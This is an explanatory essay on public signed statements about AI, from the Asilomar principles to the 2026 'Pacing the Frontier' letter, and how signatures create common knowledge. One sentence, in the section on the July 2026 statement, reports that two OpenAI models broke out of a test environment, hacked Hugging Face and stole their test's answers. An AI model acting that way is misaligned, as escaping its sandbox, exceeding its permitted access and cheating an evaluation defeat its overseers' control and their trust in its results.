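# Signing AI Principles: What Public Statements of Shared Norms Can and Cannot Do for a Research Community

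## What are signed AI principles?

Signed AI principles are public statements, signed by researchers, companies or other supporters, about how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. The best-known set is the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles*, 23 short statements that came out of a January 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. By the Institute's count, 5,720 people have signed them.

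The Future of Life Institute is a think tank that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from new technologies, mainly AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It has run many signature campaigns, some of which drew many more signatures than the Asilomar principles. *FLI Open Letters* lists 34,378 names for a letter by AI and robotics researchers on autonomous weapons, and 31,810 for a 2023 letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months.

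A signatory is a person or organisation that has publicly added its name to a text. Signing most of these letters takes a minute on a website. The Future of Life Institute confirms each signer's email address, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each entry. It marks a signature as verified only if it has had direct contact with the signer or can link to the signer's own public declaration.

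### Norms, principles and pledges

Writers on this subject use "norm", "principle" and "pledge" loosely, so it helps to fix the terms.

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow. Machine-learning researchers, for instance, expect one another not to train a model on the questions they will use to test it. No law forbids this, but a researcher who did it and published the score would lose standing with colleagues.

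A practised norm is one that shows in what a group does, rewards and disapproves of, whether or not anyone has written it down. The organisers of the Asilomar conference called theirs the "FrieNDA", a pun on the non-disclosure agreement, and followed it afterwards by posting talks only where the speaker approved. The norm is publicly known mostly because Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, mentioned it in passing while explaining why some videos might be missing.

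A written norm is a norm stated in a public text that people can read, cite and endorse. The fifth Asilomar principle, Race Avoidance, is an example: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Anyone who thinks a company is rushing its safety tests can point to that sentence and to the names under it. The principle becomes a norm only if AI developers actually expect this of one another.

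A principle is a general written statement of what people should aim at or avoid, usually without a test for compliance. A clear example, also from the Asilomar list, is "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible", because it would be hard to tell when a developer had broken it.

A pledge is a signer's written promise to do or not do something specific. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) declare that "we will neither participate in nor support" the making, trade or use of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. A breach of this pledge is easy to describe, since a signer who takes a job building such a weapon has broken it.

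### The making of the Asilomar list

The conference, Beneficial AI 2017, ran from 5 to 8 January on the same grounds where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. More than 100 people came from AI research, economics, law, ethics and philosophy. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers wanted to find out whether the field shared a vision of AI and, if so, what it was.

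The organisers did most of the drafting before the meeting. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They merged overlapping views where they could and condensed the list into a first set of principles. Then they surveyed the attendees, asking for improvements and missing principles, and substantially rewrote the list based on the answers.

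At Asilomar, the participants split into small groups to go through the revised list, proposing several new principles and rewording existing ones. In several cases they could not agree on a wording, or different groups chose different ones, so the organisers ended up with multiple versions of the same principle. Most of this presumably took place in the two-hour breakout sessions that Conn's programme shows on the Friday and the Saturday of the main conference. If so, the groups had about four hours for the whole list, and much of the work must have happened in the preparatory surveys.

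The organisers surveyed all the attendees to choose between the competing versions, measuring support for each version of each principle. A principle entered the final list only if it met a support threshold of at least 90% of the participants, and twenty-three principles did. Up to a tenth of the participants could therefore have withheld support from any given principle on the list.

Gizmodo reported soon after the meeting that discussion was often contentious. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended, told Gizmodo that the group was trying to set standards "in a field that has no cohesive identity". He thought this made the job much harder than similar efforts elsewhere.

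### What the 23 principles contain

The list has three headings. The first, Research Issues, covers five principles on the aims, funding and culture of AI research. It opens with the principle that the goal of research should be to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence", and ends with Race Avoidance.

Ethics and Values is the longest part, with thirteen principles on safety, transparency, privacy, the sharing of benefits and human control. Under Human Control, for example, the drafters wrote that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The last principle in this part is a single line against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

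The remaining five principles, listed under Longer-term Issues, concern AI much more capable than anything that existed in 2017. In Capability Caution, the drafters wrote that because the field had no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Under another of the five, systems that could rapidly become more capable or more numerous by improving or copying themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

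Of the 23 principles, only this one and two others, on catastrophic risks and on personal data and liberty, use "must". Nineteen use "should", and one, on the responsibility of designers and builders, uses neither word. None of the 23 sets a number or a deadline. The closest thing to a test is probably in Judicial Transparency, under which an AI system involved in a court's decision should give an explanation that a competent human authority could audit. Many of the principles also don't specify who has to act. One exception is Race Avoidance, which is addressed to the teams that build AI systems.

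At least some of this looseness was deliberate. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the organisers, told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret "beneficial intelligence" in many ways. He wanted developers to think about the effects of their tools, not only about making them better, stronger and faster. The organisers also made no provision for enforcing or updating the list.

Some signers read the same principle differently. The Future of Life Institute published comments from several of them, including two on Capability Caution. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said that as a scientist he of course agreed with it, since he was against unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because he took it to hint that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he thought job losses and terrorists using AI were much more pressing. Roman Yampolskiy,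 of the University of Louisville, compared the principle to practice in cryptography, where designers plan for the worst case, and concluded that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as it possibly can. The principle's wording doesn't support either reading very well. A person can decline to assume an upper limit on AI's capabilities without believing that superhuman AI is close or planning as if there were no limit.

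People kept signing the principles for years after the conference. In early 2017 Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300 signatures, 880 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The current total is 5,720, with 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from others, so the researchers' share has fallen from about 38% to 31%. The others include the physicist Stephen Hawking and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. California legislators copied all of the principles into the text of a resolution, ACR 96, which is available on LegiScan, a database of American bills.

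### Other kinds of signed text

The recent statement most similar to the Asilomar list is the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, a coalition of religious groups, labour unions, conservative media figures, progressive campaigners and AI researchers wrote it over several workshops and met in New Orleans in late January 2026 to ratify it. It has 33 principles in five groups: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, preserving human agency and liberty, and holding AI companies accountable. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shows 313 organisations and 908 individuals as signatories, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the former Obama adviser Susan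 Rice.

The coalition's 2026 statement takes its line on delegating decisions to AI systems word for word from the 2017 Asilomar principles. It also keeps the Asilomar principle that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and adds that they should be able to find out who is responsible. The 2026 statement is much stricter about the most advanced systems. The Asilomar principles called for strict controls on AI that improves itself, while the coalition wants nobody to design AI that can do so autonomously. The Asilomar principles accepted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, provided it served widely shared ideals and all of humanity. The coalition wants to prohibit its development until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

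Signing the Declaration commits a signer to surprisingly little, given its language. According to a line above the principles, the signatories "agree with the spirit of" what follows. Some organisations qualified even this agreement. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which belongs to the main American labour federation, attached a statement that supported the spirit of the principles and added eight demands about work. In the list of endorsers published alongside the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), the Project Liberty Institute noted that the provisions on legal liability and on competition between AI companies would need more elaboration.

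Other texts are far shorter. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signers, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center kept the statement brief because experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Signers agree with a claim about priorities but make no commitments about their own work.

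Individuals who sign the weapons pledge commit to much more. When it launched in July 2018, 2,400 people from 90 countries had signed it, as had more than 160 companies and organisations (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*).

Companies also sign commitments about how they will run themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the last two words being the administration's new name for AI in general. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models, the most capable ones:

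- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they turn up
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these

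The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Finally, signers can ask a government to act, as 1,171 employees of AI companies did in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026). The largest example is the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's count. The statement calls for a prohibition, with the same conditions that the Declaration's drafters later adopted.

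| Kind of text | Example | Who signs | What a signer promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List of principles | Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others | Support for the list, but no particular action |
| List of principles | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026 | 908 individuals and 313 organisations from across US politics and beyond | Agreement with the "spirit" of 33 principles |
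| One-sentence statement | Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | AI scientists, heads of AI labs and other public figures | Nothing beyond agreement with the sentence |
| Personal pledge | Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, 2018 | Individuals, companies and other organisations | To take no part in such weapons and give them no support |
| Company commitment | White House Accord on Super Intelligence, 2026 | Leaders of six AI companies, with the US president | To set up four layers of controls and audits |
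| Request to government | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Researchers, public figures and members of the public | Nothing; signers ask for a prohibition |

Real texts often combine these kinds. Some of the Declaration's principles, such as criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, are effectively requests to lawmakers, because no signer could carry them out alone. Signers of the weapons pledge begin with the principle that nobody should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. They then ask governments for international norms and laws against weapons that make this decision. Finally, they note that those laws do not yet exist and make their personal promise.

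## What does a public signature do?

Most signed AI texts commit their signers to very little, and many signers presumably held the views in the text already. A signature can still matter because other people see it. Someone who discovers that colleagues share their view may start to talk about it and act on it. A community can therefore change its behavior even if none of its members change their minds.

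### Two researchers with the same secret

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, attended the 2017 Asilomar conference and described it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He wrote that one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who hid his work on the subject from his professor and later learned that the professor was also working on it and hiding it from everyone else.

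Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, a state in which many people privately hold a view while wrongly believing that few others do. It tends to sustain itself. The postdoc presumably took the professor's silence as disapproval and kept quiet, which gave the professor the same misleading sign. Either could have ended this by speaking up, but neither wanted to go first.

The story is second-hand, and it would be hard to check because the conference's policy discouraged reports of who said what. We also can't tell from it how common such secrecy was in AI research. But it shows that two people who already agree may need information about each other more than they need arguments.

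### Common knowledge

Suppose a mutual friend had quietly told each of them that the other was interested. The postdoc would know about the professor's interest, but not that the professor knew about his, and he might still expect the professor to deny it if he raised the subject. If the friend had announced it at a lab meeting instead, each would have seen the other hear it.

After the announcement, the shared interest would be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. This matters whenever people want to act only if others do.

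The economist Thomas Schelling studied such situations in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two couldn't communicate beforehand. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People chose the station because they expected the other person to expect it, not because it has any special merit as a meeting place.

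The philosopher David Lewis gave an influential analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969). A convention such as driving on the right lasts because each driver expects the others to follow it and knows that they expect the same in return. In Lewis's account, people need only a shared basis, such as a face-to-face agreement, that plainly gives all of them the same reasons for belief. They don't have to work through an endless chain of "I know that you know."

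Michael Chwe, a political scientist, applied the idea to public ceremonies and advertising in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He found that companies selling products people prefer when others use them too, such as computers, pay more per viewer to advertise on the most popular television programmes. Viewers of these programmes know that many other people are seeing the same advertisement.

A public list of signatures can provide a shared basis of this kind. Readers learn who agrees with the text and know that the signers' colleagues, employers and rivals can read the same list. A published survey can also make it common knowledge that, say, 60% of a field holds some view. But survey respondents are usually anonymous, so readers don't learn which colleagues hold the view or whether they would defend it under their own names.

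### When is it worth speaking up?

A small model makes the role of expectations clearer. Suppose a researcher holds a view that might be unpopular. Speaking up brings a benefit *b* if enough colleagues speak up too, and a cost *c* if they don't. Staying silent brings nothing either way. If the researcher puts the chance of company at *p*, the average value of speaking up is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*

which is above zero when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*).

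Suppose the benefit of an open discussion is 1 and the harm from a damaged reputation is 3. The researcher should then speak up only if the chance that others will join in is above 3/(1 + 3), or 0.75. At a chance of 0.6, the expected value of speaking up is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. At 0.9, it is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

Everyone in this model already agrees, but they may still all stay silent. If a hundred researchers each put the chance that others will speak up too at 0.5, nobody speaks, and the silence seems to confirm their pessimism. If each puts it at 0.9, they all speak and find that they were right to do so.

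The model also shows why private information may not be enough. Suppose that after the friend quietly tells the postdoc and the professor about each other, each thinks it only 50% likely that the other has heard, and assumes that the other will stay silent if not. Each then sees at most a 50% chance that the other will speak up. That is too low for either to speak, so both keep quiet even though each knows that the other agrees.

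An announcement at a lab meeting would remove that doubt, but each might still expect the other to stay silent out of caution. A signature deals with this better because people who have signed have already spoken, and the next person considering signing can count them.

Organisers can also reduce the loss from signing alone. If allowing anonymous signatures cuts that loss from 3 to 1, for example, the chance that others will sign only has to exceed 0.5.

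### How one person can stop a cascade

People differ in how many others must act before they will. A tenured professor might speak up alone, while a junior researcher on a temporary visa might wait until most of the department has done so. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled these differences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) and called each person's number a threshold.

Suppose ten researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The one with threshold 0 speaks up unprompted, which leads the one with threshold 1 to speak. Those two lead the one with threshold 2 to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken.

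If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first researcher still speaks, but nobody is willing to be second, so the others stay silent. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. Yet an observer would see a united group in the first case and a lone eccentric in the second, and would probably conclude that the two groups held very different opinions.

For this reason, some organisers keep signatures secret until they have enough of them. If too few people sign, nobody ever sees the names. Signing then costs almost nothing if it fails, provided that people trust the organisers. With the second group of ten, whose thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, the outcome depends on how many signatures the organisers require before they publish:

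| Signatures required | People willing to sign at the start | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | One name appears and nobody follows |
| 2 | 1 | The organisers publish nothing |
| 3 | 3 | Three names appear and the other seven people follow |
| 10 | 10 | All ten names appear at once |

Requiring three signatures is enough to restart the cascade. Requiring all ten also works here, but a single refusal would keep the other nine names secret.

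Keeping signatures secret until publication doesn't protect the signers afterwards. IPTF's *Resilient civic participation*, a post on a website of the Ethereum blockchain project, gives an example from Venezuela in 2004, when some 2.4 million people signed a petition for a referendum to recall President Hugo Chávez and Luis Tascón, a member of the National Assembly, published the list. The post recommends a petition system that publishes only a count and never creates a list. That would protect signers well, but a researcher deciding whether to speak up in a small field would still not know which colleagues to count on.

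### Do public decisions change what people think others think?

The argument so far depends on people updating their guesses about one another when they see a public signal. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from American opinion on same-sex marriage. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the June 2015 Supreme Court ruling that legalised it nationwide. They measured people's own attitudes separately from perceived norms, meaning how much people thought others supported same-sex marriage.

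Their first study, conducted before the ruling, was an experiment with more than 1,600 people, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. One group read a made-up expert opinion that the Court was very likely to rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and the other read that such a ruling was very unlikely. Those who thought a favourable ruling was likely saw more public support for same-sex marriage, and their own attitudes were more favourable too.

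For the second study, Tankard and Paluck surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the real ruling. Perceived support rose sharply right after it. The team reported in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* that personal opinions didn't shift over the study's five months. The pattern was the same for liberals and conservatives.

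The effect on perceived norms appeared in both studies, but the effect on personal attitudes appeared only in the experiment. The second study has no comparison group, since the whole country heard about the ruling at the same time. The rise could partly reflect the celebrations and news coverage that followed. That wouldn't weaken the argument about signatures much, because people also hear about signed statements through publicity.

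Paluck argued in Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) that the shift matters because people often take their lead from what they believe others do and think. She and Tankard measured perceptions and attitudes, but not behaviour. Separate experiments test whether signing changes the signer's own conduct.

A public decision can also shift perceived norms away from the position it supports. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, Americans perceived more public support for abortion than they had before, possibly because they saw so much coverage of people who opposed the ruling.

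Who makes the decision may also matter. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* describes a separate study in which anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves. Inverse reported that in the 15 states that hadn't done so before 2015, bias had been falling but rose after the federal ruling. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, said their data couldn't explain the backlash, and he suspected it had since faded.

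If this carries over to AI, researchers should respond better to a statement by their own colleagues than to one from outside the field. That is far from certain, because a court ruling, unlike a signed statement, changes the law. But a list of colleagues' names is more direct evidence of what colleagues think than a ruling by nine judges is of what the public thinks.

### The AI employees' statement of July 2026

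John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. He wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms" as AI takes over more of AI research. He also wanted the labs to start designing those mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

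The statement appeared on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and stolen the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. The signers wrote that leading AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They said society may need more time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. So they asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

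The signers didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, said the signers he had talked to didn't want a pause but wanted to have the option later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

On launch day, the *Pacing the Frontier* list had 1,134 signers: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Almost a quarter (267) were anonymous. The organisers, who had help from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, evidently gathered these signatures before publishing anything, so nobody had to appear on the list alone. This gave early signers some of the protection of a secret list, whether or not the organisers had set a minimum number of signers.

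By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison, so about 86% of those signers had joined before the list was published. Any cascade of signatures that publication set off in those first days was small, although delays in checking new names may have hidden part of it.

It's also unclear how much readers learned from the signatures. In a June post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for an international organisation that could slow AI development when necessary. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* notes that Anthropic had published a similar statement the week before. Readers probably learned little from the signatures of Amodei and Pachocki, whose companies had already taken this position. They probably learned more from those of the hundreds of less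 prominent employees, and of the senior people at Google and Meta, which were more guarded. In ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a report by CNN, OpenAI and Anthropic both commented favourably, while Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond.

### Why agreement isn't enough to slow down

Common knowledge can make it safe to say that AI development may need to slow down, but it doesn't by itself make it safe for a company to slow down. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), reported that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, so both defect even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

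We can see the difference using the numbers from the speaking-up model. Suppose a lab gains 1 if all the labs slow down together and loses 3 if it slows down alone. It gains nothing if every lab races, and 2 if it races while the others slow down. Racing is then better whether the others slow down (2 against 1) or race (0 against −3). Even if the lab's managers were certain that every rival wanted to slow down, they would still do better by racing.

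If inspectors could catch a lab that broke an agreement to slow down, and the penalty wiped out its gain of 2, racing would be worth 0 whatever the other labs did. Slowing down would be worthwhile once the chance that others would slow down too passed 0.75, the same threshold as for the researcher deciding whether to speak up. Common knowledge would then help.

The signers' request therefore makes good sense, because they asked for the tools that could turn the first situation into the second. Experts told Nolan much the same thing, that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules.

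### How the US government responded

More people in the industry spoke out over the following weeks. In early September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On 11 September Amodei said that Anthropic and its rivals must slow down, and asked for an antitrust waiver so they could coordinate on safety. Altman and Elon Musk agreed the same day.

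This is roughly what the threshold model would predict after 1,134 people had spoken up together. But the Hugging Face hack and rapid gains in AI capabilities also gave these people reasons to speak, and several had done so before July. The sequence is therefore weak evidence that the signatures caused any of it.

President Trump was unmoved, telling reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising things that wouldn't happen. A day later he claimed that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

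The White House accord at the end of September went some way towards outside checks on AI companies. But it left the companies to police themselves, with only what Basu called a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". The core of the request was an international effort, and the response to that was closer to a refusal. The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) three days after the accord was signed.

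In July, two readers had anticipated the problem in comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). One thought employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, and expected this one to fail because it was aimed at US policy. The other, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, found such letters very useful. This reader wrote that officials know they can't judge the technology themselves, and that credible public signals give them cover to do more. Both could be right, since cover helps only officials who already want to act.

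### When the appearance outruns the agreement

Alexander thought the Asilomar conference did a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued alignment research, but in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

He had noticed that the programme's mix of topics helped. It covered autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and job losses, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle, so attendees could tell their friends they had come for the other topics. Prominent researchers who publicly doubted that superintelligence was a concern sat in the audience while speakers called for an end to the taboo and got applause. Anyone reading the guest list could easily mistake these researchers' attendance for support.

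Strictly speaking, a false appearance of agreement creates shared belief, not common knowledge, because nobody can know something false. The difference doesn't matter at first, because people act on what they believe. In the example of the ten researchers, the cascade stopped after one person. If an organiser had falsely convinced the rest that two people had spoken, both researchers with a threshold of 2 would have spoken up and the others would have followed, producing a real consensus.

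The bluff can also fail. In a group with one threshold of 0, one of 2 and eight of 9, it would persuade only one more person to come forward, who would then find that just one colleague had done the same. That person would be exposed and would probably trust the next list less. Sceptics who saw an exaggerated consensus might also wrongly conclude that they were alone, which would be another case of pluralistic ignorance.

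Signing a statement is better evidence of agreement than attending a conference because the signer endorses particular words, but the evidence is weaker when those words are vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, commented on *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause, and Mowshowitz reproduced his comments. Soares suspected that the public would read "address emerging risks" as referring to models hacking other companies, while some signers meant that AI could wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought this was the right decision. He wrote that a plainer sentence about the option to stop would have lost a lot of signatures.

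The signers' comments differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the *Pacing the Frontier* website that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive.

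All three could sign honestly, because the request was only for tools. The signatures therefore established the fairly narrow point that many people at rival companies want there to be a way to slow AI development. Some news coverage went further. Euronews' headline, *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026), attributes to the signers a request they hadn't made, and the CNN report opened in a similar way. Someone who read only the news could easily have believed that the signers agreed on slowing down immediately. In this case, it was mainly the press that overstated the agreement, and anyone could check the coverage against a short public text.

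It is harder to infer the views of people who didn't sign. Mowshowitz quoted a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which the signers made up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. The rest may have disagreed, worried about their employer's reaction or not got round to it.

When nearly everyone in a group has signed a letter, a missing name is conspicuous, and some people may sign to avoid awkward questions. In November 2023, for example, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board bring back Altman, whom it had just dismissed. The July 2026 signers were under much less of this pressure, so each of their signatures is probably better evidence of what the signer thought.

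## Why sign before the field agrees?

When the Asilomar principles appeared in 2017, AI researchers disagreed about how capable AI would become, how soon, and which risks deserved attention first. Writing rules before settling those questions can still make sense. By the time a field agrees, some of its members may have strong reasons to reject a rule they would once have accepted, and the technology may be much harder to change.

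### Agreeing before anyone has won

Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher who studies moral judgement, thinks people should agree on rules for powerful AI before they know who will control it. He told Conn (2017, *Joshua Greene Interview*) that most people are now comfortable saying humanity's most powerful creation should serve the common good, but that whoever gets that power might feel differently. He saw the practical value of the Asilomar principles in setting expectations "while the veil is still mostly on".

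The veil of ignorance is a thought experiment that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls developed in different ways. Someone behind the veil chooses the rules of a society without knowing which of its members they will be. They can't favour their own class, talents or wealth, so they have reason to choose rules that are fair to everyone.

Harsanyi, writing in the 1950s, supposed that the chooser has an equal chance of being each person. A rational chooser then picks the rules that give the highest average well-being, so the argument supports utilitarianism. Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave the choosers no probabilities. He argued that they would choose cautiously, protecting everyone's basic liberties first and accepting inequalities of wealth only where these help the worst-off.

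Suppose four labs are equally likely to be the first to build a very powerful AI. If the winner keeps the benefits, it gets 8 and the others get nothing. If the labs have agreed to share, each gets 3, and the total is larger because nobody has to rush. Harsanyi's chooser compares an average of 2 with an average of 3 and prefers to share. Rawls's chooser compares the worst outcomes, 0 and 3, and also prefers to share. But if sharing gave each lab only 1.5, Harsanyi's chooser would rather gamble on winning, while Rawls's would still share.

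Greene was talking about real ignorance, which fades, whereas anyone can step behind the imaginary veil at any time. With the first set of numbers, a lab stops wanting to share once it puts its own chance of winning above 37.5%, even if that estimate is wrong. If each of the four labs put its chance at 40%, none would agree to share, although the estimates add up to 160% and can't all be right.

Greene accepted that people in 2017 could already judge some countries and firms more likely to win than others. Many signers also had no prospect of owning such a system, so they gave up nothing by promising to share it. His argument applies best to people running labs that might win.

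It's also unclear how much an early agreement would restrain the winner. Greene didn't think the principles were binding, but he hoped that a winner who wanted to keep everything would have to defy an already widespread expectation. In the example, the winner gains 5 by breaking the agreement (8 instead of 3), so the damage to its reputation would have to outweigh that gain to deter it.

### Steering a technology while it is young

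The British scholar David Collingridge was more concerned with technologies themselves becoming hard to change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so much of the economy and daily life depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. City planners could easily have restricted cars in 1900, for example, but hardly anyone could have predicted what cars would do to cities.

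Matthew Cobb, a British biologist who has written a history of genetic engineering, argues in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality. He thinks it is already too late to do much about AI until its harms become overwhelming.

But the dilemma only partly supports signing early, because people who write rules early also know the least about what the rules should be. Collingridge's own advice was to favour decisions whose mistakes can be corrected quickly and cheaply. By that standard, early principles are a good idea if they can be amended. They are also safer when they depend less on technical forecasts. Race Avoidance, which asks developers not to cut corners on safety, would make sense for almost any kind of AI, while a rule about a particular training method could be obsolete within a year.

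### A draft to argue with

A draft also gives people something specific to disagree about. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that people in the lunchtime discussions at Asilomar readily said "of course" to most principles, but that some needed modifying (Conn, 2017, *Bart Selman Interview*).

After the conference, Conn's interviews covered the list principle by principle, and some of the answers were much more specific than a general conversation about AI ethics would have produced. Greene asked whether "verifiably" safe meant mathematically proven, which might be impossible. He also couldn't see what would violate the principle that humans should choose how to delegate decisions to AI, since people have in some sense delegated every decision an AI makes. In *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017), Susan Craw of Robert Gordon University liked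 the principle on cooperation, trust and transparency, but suspected it would work better in universities than in companies. John Havens, who ran an AI ethics initiative at the engineering association IEEE, wanted the next sentence to tell people what to do next.

Drafters who want broad agreement may include little that people could dispute. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn (2017), in *Susan Schneider Interview*, that "if you add too much content you're never going to get shared ideals".

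No one had to sign anything to raise these objections. So this is a good argument for publishing a draft early, but a weaker one for collecting names early. People may read a text more carefully before signing it, but organisers can't easily fix a sentence that thousands have already endorsed.

### The 1974 pause in DNA research

Biologists tried early agreement four decades before the AI conference. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces, making recombinant DNA. They could then put it into bacteria, which would copy it as they multiplied. Some feared they might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer genes. Their usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut.

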